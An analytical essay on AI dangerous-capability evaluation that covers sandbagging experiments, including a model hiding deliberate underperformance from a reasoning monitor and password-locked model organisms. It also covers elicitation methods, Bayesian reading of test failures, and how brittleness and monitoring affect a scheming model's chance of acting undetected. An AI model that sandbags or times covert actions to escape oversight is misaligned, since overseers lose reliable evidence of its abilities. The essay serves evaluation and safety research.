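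Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could undermine the negative finding in biology but not the positive one in hacking, because a model cannot fake a working attack by holding back. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitoring model that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately missed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment shows that Astra could hide underperformance when told to, but does not suggest that it did so in the biology tests.

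### Anthropic and the CB-2 threshold

In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could functionally replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though with some uncertainty.

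Claude Opus 5.5 received the same classification three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model bases the judgment largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in July, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5.

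Comparing a new model with a similar earlier one is sensible when both were given the same tests, but any mistake in the earlier judgment carries over. If better elicitation would have removed the weaknesses used to rule out the capability in Mythos 5.1, the conclusion about Opus 5.5 is also too reassuring.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, describes a mix of automated and human-run tests and highlights how much the decision depends on the human-run ones. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026 and involved designing RNA sequences. Tests with skilled people may elicit more from a model than a fixed set of questions does, but they are slow and expensive, so they are harder to repeat with many different set-ups.

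In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to treating a model's weaknesses as reassuring. Anthropic had noted that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks, often making them more elaborate than needed. Mowshowitz thinks such failures matter less than what a clever user could get from the model. In METR's terms, both weaknesses look more like trade-offs than real failures, because a user could tell the model to check less and keep its plans simple.

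Anthropic's reasoning is more defensible for its own threshold than it would be for hacking. One working attack can meet much of OpenAI's definition, whereas replacing an expert requires sound judgment throughout a long project. A user who keeps correcting the model supplies some of the missing expertise. But MCNAIR describes the threat as a well-resourced team, which might well include people who could make those corrections. The disagreement is about how much skill to assume in the user, so repeating the same tests would not resolve it.

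The two companies also handled doubt differently. OpenAI treated its uncertainty about hacking as enough reason for stricter controls, while Anthropic remained somewhat uncertain about Mythos 5.1 and still classed it below CB-2. Their evidence also differed, since Astra's preliminary scores were very strong and Mythos 5.1 had visible weaknesses. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its recent Fable models, which should reduce the harm if its judgment is wrong.

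### What a null result in the laboratory excludes

Written tests can only suggest whether a model would help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 beginners a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

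It would be easy to summarise this as "language models do not help". But the percentages correspond to only four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, and a standard approximation gives its 95% interval:

$$\exp\left(\ln 0.79 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac14-\tfrac1{77}+\tfrac15-\tfrac1{76}}\right) \approx 0.22 \text{ to } 2.8.$$

The result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three quarters or nearly tripling it, though this approximation is rough because there were so few successes. Even if the models had truly doubled the rate, a trial of this size would probably have found no significant difference.

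A later estimate combined results from the individual tasks, which gave the researchers many more successes to analyze. It put the success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times as high with a language model as without one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a developer considers help dangerous only when it triples a novice's chance of success on a task, the trial supports a claim that these models fall short of that threshold. The trial does not support that claim if the threshold is doubling, because 2 lies inside the interval.

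The bound on a single task may also allow too large an effect over a whole project. If a model multiplied the chance of success on each of three independent tasks by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. That increase is still within the wide interval for the core sequence.

Novices are the right people to test if the concern is what novices can do, because their skill at prompting is part of what limits them. But the models dated from mid-2025. Extending the bound to a 2026 model would require a new trial or a good argument that the newer model helps no more than the old ones. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, and writes that further laboratory studies may change this.

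### The structure of an inability argument

In a safety case, all this evidence has to support a conclusion about the model in use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer can reach one. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden flaws a model inserts in company code each month. The developer then builds a test task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the harm.

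To assess the risk of human misuse, the developer has a team of testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model. The argument holds if the team is at least as capable as those people. A hundred full-time contractors would probably outmatch the lone terrorists likely to use a model, but not every researcher who might improve its scaffolding over the next few years. Redwood Research therefore suggests rerunning the tests as methods improve. This works only while the developer controls the model, since nobody can recall a stolen copy.

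The developer must also argue that the model itself was not holding back. One way is to list every plausible cause of underperformance, show that helpful-only training would remove most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely. For example, this training would probably reveal and remove an aversion to harmful tasks. It might never reveal sandbagging on only a few crucial tests, so that possibility needs a separate argument.

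Redwood Research gives three possible grounds for thinking sandbagging unlikely:

- The model cannot work out how to sandbag.
- Its scores follow the trend set by earlier models.
- It does well on easy problems and worse on hard ones, as an honest model normally would.

The first was plausible for the models Redwood Research had in mind, which it thought could barely reason this way. It is much harder to claim for Astra, which can underperform on request and keep the plan out of its written reasoning.

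The trend in Astra's scores is hard to interpret. Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges on an internal hacking test, up from one for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 0.528 on the virus-shell test against Sol's 0.529. A model that hid its biological ability could produce this pattern, and so could one whose training had improved its hacking much more than its biology. SecureBio also found gains on some other biology tasks, which makes it less likely that Astra was hiding its biological ability in general. Redwood Research warns that many abilities develop too unpredictably for a break in the trend to be strong evidence.

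If a developer cannot show that sandbagging is unlikely, it can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. It then has to argue that a model that sandbags on the final test would also have sandbagged during training, and that training would have corrected it. Splitting the tasks at random helps with the first point, but may fail when there are few tasks. With ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, the model could sandbag on a single task that happens to be in the test set, which would have the same effect as Oak's selective underperformance.

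Redwood Research accepts that elicitation need not be perfect if there is a safety margin. The margin has to be at least $\delta$, the most that a better set-up could add to the best score found. Astra's best score was 0.30 below the threshold on the coronavirus test but only 0.072 below it on the virus-shell test. A small improvement in elicitation could push the second score above its threshold while leaving the first below.

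Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a related argument about all of the company's models. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists among its limitations that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. Either would mean that the developer had chosen too small a $\delta$.

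## How much a failure on altered items should change a belief

Choosing $\delta$ means judging how likely a capable model would be to fail the tests that the evaluated model failed. The cases described so far give some basis for that judgment.

| Model and test | Alteration | Drop (% correct) | What restored performance | What the recovery shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, school mathematics | New names and numbers | 60.0 to 39.7 | Writing a program for a computer to run: 66.6 | It could turn most of the stories into the right calculations |
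| GPT-4o, school mathematics | A distracting clause | 94.9 to 63.1 | New items, without the clauses a judging model found relevant: a loss of 2 points at most | It could ignore a clearly irrelevant clause, but the original items remain unchecked |
| GPT-4, letter puzzles | A shuffled alphabet | To 21.7, far below people | Running code: 58 | It could find many of the rules once it could count |
| GPT-4, false-belief stories | A transparent container | About 90 on Kosinski's tasks, 20 here | A sentence saying the character recognises the contents: 90 | It could use what a character knows if the story stated it |
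| Gemma-2-9B, science questions | Reworded prompts | 90 to 25, best to worst | Scoring the written answers by meaning: 90 on average | It knew the answers, and the scoring missed them |
| Nine models, hacking exercises | Useless code and comments | 98 to 64 | Nobody reran the failures with more tokens | Nothing yet |
| GPT-4o, hacking exercises | None, but basic scaffolding | No drop; it scored 31 | Better scaffolding and five attempts: 93 | The low score came mostly from the set-up |
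| Oak, hacking exercises | Password left out | 13 points | Training on one worked solution: a gain of about 35 points | It had a hidden ability and probably learned something too |

Gemma-2's recovery is the clearest because only the scoring changed. Hua and colleagues got the same 90.3% average when GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini as the judge, so the result does not depend on a single judge.

The table can't show how often a drop is misleading. Researchers are more likely to publish a recovery than a second failure, and the table leaves out weaker recoveries, such as those of Gemma-2B in Długosz and colleagues' mathematics tests and GPT-3.5 on the false-belief stories.

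### Belief before and after a failure

Call a model able if some setting open to a relevant actor would bring it to the dangerous level of accuracy, and let $F$ be a failure on the altered items. The chance that a model is able and fails is $P(\text{able}) \times P(F \mid \text{able})$, and the same holds for unable models. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a failing model is able:

$$\frac{P(\text{able} \mid F)}{P(\text{unable} \mid F)} = \frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})} \times \frac{P(F \mid \text{able})}{P(F \mid \text{unable})}.$$

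The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the failure should hardly change anyone's mind.

Suppose 100 of 200 models have a dangerous capability. With weak elicitation, 60 of the capable models and 95 of the others fail on altered items. Capable models account for 60 of these 155 failures, so a failure lowers the chance that a model is capable from 50% to 39%. With strong elicitation, only 10 of the capable models fail, while 95 of the others still do. Capable models then account for 10 of 105 failures, so a failure lowers the chance to about 10%.

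The result also depends on what the tester believed beforehand:

| Belief that the model is able, before the test | After a failure with weak elicitation | After a failure with strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

If closely related models can already do the task, a 0.90 probability that the model can do it too may be reasonable before testing, and even a failure under strong elicitation does not settle whether it can.

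All these inputs are invented, and the one that matters most is how often able models fail. Faulty items, auxiliary demands, bad scoring, weak elicitation and sandbagging all raise that rate. If each had an independent 10% chance of making an able model fail, such models would fail 41% of the time, and a failure would lower an even prior to 0.30. The failure rate of unable models matters less. It is 0.95 rather than 1 because an unable model occasionally passes by guessing or remembering an answer, and raising it to 0.99 would move the weak-elicitation result only from 0.39 to 0.38.

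Some disputes about altered items are about how often an able model would fail them. Hodel and West wrote that if GPT-3 could truly reason by analogy without examples, it should do about equally well on any alphabet. That amounts to saying that an able model would rarely fail. If it would fail 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model is able from 0.5 to 0.05. Anyone who thinks that difficulty with counting makes most able models fail should stay much closer to 0.39.

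### What 60 failures rule out

Suppose a model attempts 60 tasks and fails them all. If its true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

So the tester can say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 5%. A handy approximation for $n$ failures is $3/n$.

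This bound limits $a(e)$ only for the elicitation setting $e$ that the tester used. More attempts reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but not the uncertainty about other settings. On AISI's simulated corporate network, for example, 600 failed runs with too few tokens would have given a bound of 0.5% on a task that models could complete with a larger token budget.

The bound also applies only to tasks from the same set, a limit that Barnett and Thiergart noted for test scores in general. Sixty attempts at one exercise are even weaker evidence, because they bound the success rate only on that exercise.

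### Estimating the inputs from known cases

Tests on model organisms could replace some of the invented numbers with measured ones. A tester would take password-locked models, apply the usual elicitation without the password, and count how often the ability stays hidden. That share estimates $P(F \mid \text{able})$. To claim with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1, the tester would need to elicit the ability from 29 locked models without a failure, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

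Existing experiments are much smaller. Taylor and colleagues made ten model organisms, including five for a trial game, and only four of the ten were sandbaggers. They say this is too few to estimate detection rates.

The trial also suggests that the answer depends on how researchers build the models. The blinded team there caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. The trial models were simpler, and at least one had learned from examples in which a model followed instructions to underperform. The later sandbaggers had learned to imitate a real weaker model, and the team did far worse. An estimate based on sandbaggers that are easy to catch would therefore make a tester's failures look more informative than they are.

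Estimating $P(F \mid \text{unable})$ requires models that lack the ability. Taylor and colleagues had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability, so small models that never had it are a safer choice.

Ordinary models can serve as known cases too. Barnett and Thiergart cite tests in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. With better scaffolding, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several attempts. An evaluation team that hadn't seen the better scaffolding could try its own procedure on the same model and flaws. Repeating this with many pairs of models and tasks would show how often the team misses an ability that nobody is hiding, though it would reveal little about sandbagging.

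### Telling elicitation from help

A recovery is evidence of ability only if the tester didn't supply the ability along with the change. Three conditions separate elicitation from help:

- The change carries no information about the answer.
- It does not produce the same gain in a model known to lack the ability.
- The gain carries over to fresh items.

Taylor and colleagues required that their passwords contain no information that would help a model do the task. Oak's password was a two-space indent in the prompt's list of tools, instead of the usual four. Oak hacked better with this password, even though the indent could not have taught it how to hack.

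Training is harder to classify. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes calling it elicitation if it increases the frequency of answers the model could already produce within a realistic budget, and creation if it brings new answers within reach. A tester can check which occurred by sampling the untrained model many times. If the model solves a problem in 1% of tries, 300 tries will include a correct solution about 95% of the time, so training that makes the solution routine has not created it. This works for programs and proofs, but not for multiple-choice questions, where repeated guessing will eventually produce the right letter.

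A very large gain can still be elicitation. Li and Liu analyse a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. If $p$ is an answer's probability before training, $q$ its probability after fully successful training, $R$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, then

$$\log\frac{q(\text{right})}{q(\text{wrong})} = \log\frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{wrong})} + \frac{R(\text{right}) - R(\text{wrong})}{\beta}.$$

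Suppose the model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. With a reward difference of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the probability of the right answer to about 96%, although it only shifts probability between two answers the model could already give.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model takes in from its training examples. They record how surprised the model is by each correct answer just before training on it, in bits, and subtract its average surprise on new items once training is over:

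$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the surprise at example $i$ and $L$ is the final average. Say the surprise starts at 1 bit and ends at 0.1. A model that gets there after two examples has absorbed about 1.8 bits, while one that improves steadily over 200 examples has absorbed about 90. A big improvement from very few bits suggests that the ability was mostly there already.

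Quick improvement after a little training isn't conclusive evidence that a model already had an ability, as Donoway and colleagues show with simple mathematical models. A single example can resolve many bits of uncertainty about which rule applies, and early gains may come only from learning the answer format. They also note that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training.

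The code tool meets the three conditions fairly well. It gave GPT-4 the positions of letters in an alphabet already in the prompt, but no hint of the rule. The gain also carried over to a newly shuffled alphabet. Webb and colleagues tested an older GPT-4 whose training data ended before the puzzles appeared. Without code, it did about as badly as the newer one, so the tool made the difference. But nobody ran a control in which a model known to be unable to find such rules got the same tool. There is indirect evidence that the tool didn't supply the answers, since 46% of GPT-4's errors with code followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

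Li and Liu would give a less favourable verdict, because they list tool use as a way to expand what a model can reach. Lewis and Mitchell would also object. Either way, a claim that a model lacks a capability has to hold when the model can use any tool that a relevant actor has.

The added sentence in the ice-cream story fails the no-information condition because it states that Anna recognises what is in the container, which is the inference the story was testing. GPT-4 gained 69 points from the sentence and GPT-3.5 only 32, so it wasn't enough by itself. The gain is not a fluke of one or two stories, since Pi and colleagues count an improvement in 13 of 14, though GPT-4 had already answered one of these perfectly. But each story needed its own sentence, and GPT-4 did not learn to make the inference where the sentence was missing, so the recovery is partly due to help. It would still count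 against a claim that a model lacks a capability for misuse if a human accomplice could supply the same hints, but a model deceiving its overseers alone would have nobody to supply them.

The single demonstration has to be judged separately for each test. In noughts and crosses, it contained the whole answer, and honest models gained as much from it as sandbaggers did, so it was help. On the hacking exercises, one worked solution could directly give away at most one of 78 flags, or 1.3 points, but Oak gained about 35 points. Most of that gain must therefore have come from other exercises.

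How much of Oak's gain was hidden ability is less certain, since the password restored only 13 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an honest model, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one demonstration, and the same 10 points when the demonstration came from a programming test instead. A fair estimate of Oak's hidden ability would subtract from its gain whatever an honest model of similar strength gains from the same hacking transcript.

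### Does this make danger unfalsifiable?

If a tester can blame every failure on poor elicitation, it may seem that no result could count against the claim that a model is dangerous. Developers could reasonably complain that they are being asked for an impossible proof.

Proof is impossible without an assumption about $\delta$, but evidence can still make a claim improbable. A failure lowers the probability that a model is capable if capable models fail that test less often than incapable ones. Dismissing every failure would require believing that no test separates the two groups, yet a single demonstration unlocked both sandbaggers in the main auditing game.

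People who blame a failure on elicitation should say which change would help. Webb and colleagues did this when they predicted that GPT-4 would recover if it could count. They were right about many of the puzzles but not about those with an out-of-place letter, where the counting explanation lost support. If testers keep making the proposed changes and the model keeps failing, elicitation should become a less convincing explanation.

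How fast the evidence builds up depends on how varied the tests are. An able model fails the strong elicitation above 10% of the time, so three independent failures would reduce an even prior to about 0.1%. But if 5% of able models resist every method the tester has, as the circuit-broken models resisted nearly everything, one failure is just as informative as before, while three reduce the prior only to about 5.5%, because the later tests mostly repeat the first. A tester learns more by changing the tools, the scoring and the weights than by running the same kind of test again.

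Failures therefore deserve real weight when the elicitation is strong and varied and the tester has shown that it reveals abilities in models known to have them. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic, writing that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence of its absence. That is true of most single tests, but a failure with a likelihood ratio near 0.1 is substantial evidence of absence.

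They do accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse if the testers outmatch the attackers, which is much the same condition Redwood Research sets. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not governments, whose abilities are secret. They also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss some threats or elicit too little of a model's capability.

Even very convincing failures would not rule out success with new scaffolding, or a kind of sandbagging that no model organism resembles. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model which narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn the missing skill from material in its prompt during the task. A misaligned system acting alone might also use abilities that its evaluators failed to elicit. The tests also cover only the dangers that someone thought of. A language model also trained on genetic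 data, for example, might notice a biological threat that no human had considered.

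## When an unreliable ability is less dangerous

Failures on altered items rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, but they can still reassure a developer. A hacking method that works under only one wording may be useless against a real company, and a lie that fails at the first unexpected question won't fool a supervisor for long. How reassuring these failures should be depends on who is using the ability and what happens when it fails.

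### Robustness as part of an ability

Lewis and Mitchell expect a system that reasons in a general way to do about as well on unfamiliar versions of a task as on familiar ones, so they took the drop on shuffled alphabets as evidence against the ability itself. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell extends the point to paid work. Most jobs require people to adapt to changes as they happen, and benchmark accuracy doesn't measure whether a model can. Crime and deception also require adapting, because defenders patch their software and supervisors ask follow-up questions. If small changes defeat a model, it will run into them even when nobody is trying to stop it.

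Mitchell also observes that people who have one skill usually have similar ones, while models often don't. This weakens inferences from a model's failures as well as from its successes. If a model's result on one problem is a poor guide to its result on a similar one, then the model's failure on an altered false-belief story is a poor guide to whether it could deceive a supervisor.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a capability as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". Trying here means only that the model's output is best explained by its aiming at the task. They imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every word at random. It would occasionally get a sum right, but nobody would say it could add. To check whether a real model is trying to add, a tester can see whether its answer changes when the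 numbers change and stays the same when the question is reworded.

Perturbation tests are part of the evidence for an ability, but a brittle model can still have the ability. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt, so a model that adds reliably under one prompt can add even if it fails under 20 others. They also let the required reliability vary with the capability, since a single instance of something like hate speech may be a concern. And they distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create malware itself.

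Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, show why this last distinction matters for scheming. They compare research on scheming with attempts to teach apes language, where videos revealed that Nim Chimpsky's trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs. A human similarly helped GPT-4 in a well-known episode in which the model supposedly tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The episode shows what a model and a human helper could do together, which is the right question for misuse, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

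Summerfield and colleagues also reject the argument that anecdotes are sufficient evidence when the worst case is severe. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of wrong calls can distinguish the two. This is a good objection to inferring a tendency to scheme from one transcript, but it is weaker when the anecdote is a working attack, because an attack can do damage once even if nobody can reproduce it.

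### Repeated attempts and unchecked chains

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses this formula to separate accuracy, the chance of success on one try, from capability, which requires only that a correct answer be within reach. The paper counts a question as within reach if $p$ exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. By contrast, a plan that requires all $N$ of its steps to succeed does so with probability $p^N$, if the steps are independent.

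| Task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ten attempts at one problem, 20% each | 89% |
| Twenty steps, 90% each, with no checks | 12% |
| The same steps, redoing any failed step once | 82% |
| Ten attempts at the whole unchecked plan | 73% |

The 89% figure matters to an attacker only if they can recognise the successful attempt. Someone writing attack code can run it to see whether it works. A beginner with ten laboratory protocols may have no idea which one works, and trying them all takes time and materials. Checking also helps with the 20-step plan, where one chance to redo each failed step raises the chance of success from 12% to 82%.

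The assumption that attempts are independent can fail badly. Suppose a model solves one problem in five every time and never solves the others. It averages 20% on a single attempt, and giving it ten attempts at each problem doesn't raise the share it solves. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar contrast to interpret drops in score. In its example, a model originally solves nine of ten tasks on every attempt. If it later solves six every time and four never, it has lost capability. If it still solves nine at least once in four attempts, but none on all four, it has lost only reliability, and an attacker who can keep retrying loses very little.

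A model can therefore score lower on a standard measure of reliability and still be more useful for misuse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of a model's results by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the model's success rate on each task. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while a model that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but with ten independent attempts per task, the first still solves half the tasks and the second solves about 99.9% of them.

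Real models fall somewhere in between. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs, which found that in 83% of the sets, a model succeeded every time or failed every time on a task. If the runs were independent, about 60% would be expected. Retrying the same prompt therefore helps less than the formula implies. But an attacker can also change the prompt, and when a model is brittle, changing the prompt turns some failures into successes.

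A model that has failed a task many times may still succeed for someone who keeps trying. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as effectively impossible for a model after 128 failed attempts, but notes that the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. At that rate, 100 more independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success.

The 12% figure for the unchecked plan is no more reliable, because the plan's success rate also depends on how errors are spread across runs. If nine runs in ten go perfectly and the tenth fails at every step, each step succeeds 90% of the time and so does the plan. If every run contains exactly two errors, steps still succeed 90% of the time but the plan never does. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

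Some agents seem bad at such repairs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. No response removed the error in any of the runs. These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because a run that recovered fully would not be among the failures. A language model annotated the runs and may have misjudged what counted as contrary evidence.

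Researchers have also used the drop in success on longer tasks to infer how errors accumulate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a roughly constant chance of failing per unit of task length. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

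Zhao shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten. The agent then completes 72% of one-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour ones. A single constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 7% at eight hours, so the rate appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests that the rate was neither constant nor falling for five leading models in an older release of METR's data. But the analysis relies on assumptions that the data can't verify, and in a newer release the result depends on how researchers obtained the human completion times. For now, nobody can confidently calculate a model's chance of completing a long covert plan from its success on short tasks.

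### Two kinds of elicitation

Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of a model, using the stand-in testers described earlier. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerous the model might become if inputs in deployment bring out behaviour that the test did not. For this second kind, the developer needs a stand-in for the model, such as a version trained to do the dangerous task as well as it can.

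A test might ask a model, in one sentence, to hide a flaw in a short program. In deployment, the same model might work for weeks in a company's code, with access to old bug reports and all of its reviewer's past comments. Those inputs could help it hide a flaw much more than the test prompt did, even though nobody wrote them for that purpose.

Brittleness matters little when estimating the most a person could do with a model, because a person who finds a working prompt can keep using it. It matters more when a model acts alone, because the model has to work from the inputs it receives and find a workable framing itself, like GPT-4 with the unlabelled inference in the ice-cream story. Its performance across realistic deployment inputs is then more relevant than its performance with the best prompt a specialist could devise. Its average performance is still not a safe upper bound, because a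 widely used model receives millions of inputs and some may happen to suit it.

### What a failure costs

A model that tries to copy itself or mislead its supervisor may get caught on its first failure, whereas a person testing attack code on their own computer can fail a thousand times unnoticed. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner, so it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The agent wasn't scheming, but its error was easy to discover because the renamed account stayed in the system where anyone could find it.

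Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure exposes the model with probability $d$, after which it gets no more chances. If it can otherwise keep trying, and attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding before anyone catches it is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

| Chance that a failure exposes the model | Robust model, 80% per attempt | Brittle model, 20% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
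| 100% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 89% | 33% |
| 10% | 98% | 71% |
| 1% | over 99% | 96% |

Brittleness makes the model a quarter as likely to succeed when every failure leads to exposure, but it makes hardly any difference when almost no failures do. The protection therefore depends on both brittleness and oversight. The same formula applies to human attackers once they move from practice targets to a defended network.

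A capable model might avoid many of these failures by choosing when to act. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time in the tenth of situations it handles well and 5% of the time elsewhere. A test that samples all situations would show a 13.5% success rate, but a model that acts only in the favourable ones would succeed 90% of the time. This requires the model to identify those situations. Rabanser and colleagues measure a similar ability when they test whether a model's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, and they find that this predictability still needs work. A brittle model that is poor at predicting its own success would often act at the wrong time. Users have good reason to want models to get better at this, but the improvement would also remove some of the protection.

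A model could also retry where nobody sees the failures, by drafting several versions of a lie in its reasoning or testing code in a private workspace. Models already check their work repeatedly when they can. Redwood Research notes that agents on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, called the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did. But a model has no such program for measuring whether a supervisor trusts it, and METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle in settings without clear feedback. Those agents used models well behind those of 2026, so the finding is more useful for deciding where to look for a weakness than as evidence that one remains.

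A missing side skill offers even less protection if the model can write its own tools, as GPT-4 did unprompted in the letter puzzles. A developer who wants to cite brittleness as a safeguard against a model acting alone should therefore test the model while letting it run code, reason at length and skip any item. Its success rate on the items it attempts is a better guide to the danger than its average over all items.

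### Which inability claims brittleness can support

Brittleness provides almost no evidence of inability when people misusing a model can easily retry and recognise success. This is true of much hacking, at least while the attacker is preparing. Brittleness is stronger evidence when retrying is difficult or the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one, as with a novice in a laboratory. Even then, a claim of inability should specify the type of user, because an expert could catch many of the errors that defeat a novice.

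The case for treating brittleness as a safeguard is strongest when a model must carry out a long plan alone, with little feedback and a high chance that a mistake will expose it. Such a plan needs a very high success rate, which models reach only on much shorter tasks. In METR's 2025 data, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, tasks completed 99% of the time would be 69 times shorter, so an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time could reach 99% only on tasks of under nine minutes. This estimate depends on the assumption of a constant failure rate. It also supports only the claim that the model is unlikely to complete the plan before someone notices, not that it is unable to.

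A model would also have to be inclined to attempt the plan. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to test that propensity separately from capability. A failure on altered items is evidence only about capability.

Any such claim holds only for a short time. Redwood Research applies its bounds only to "stationary" deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. In METR's 2025 data, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time doubled about every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the length they completed half the time. METR has since measured faster growth. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability across 15 models released over 24 months, but this does not mean the claim will hold for longer, because they designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. A model can complete far more of its long tasks while remaining just as inconsistent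 on the ones at the limit of its ability, and the number it completes matters more to a supervisor.

The developer should therefore tie the claim to a particular model, set of tools and level of monitoring, and test again when any of them changes. Monitoring is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the model. If a company stops reviewing most of an agent's work, so that the chance of a failure exposing the agent falls from 50% to 1%, the brittle model in the table goes from a 33% to a 96% chance of success without improving.
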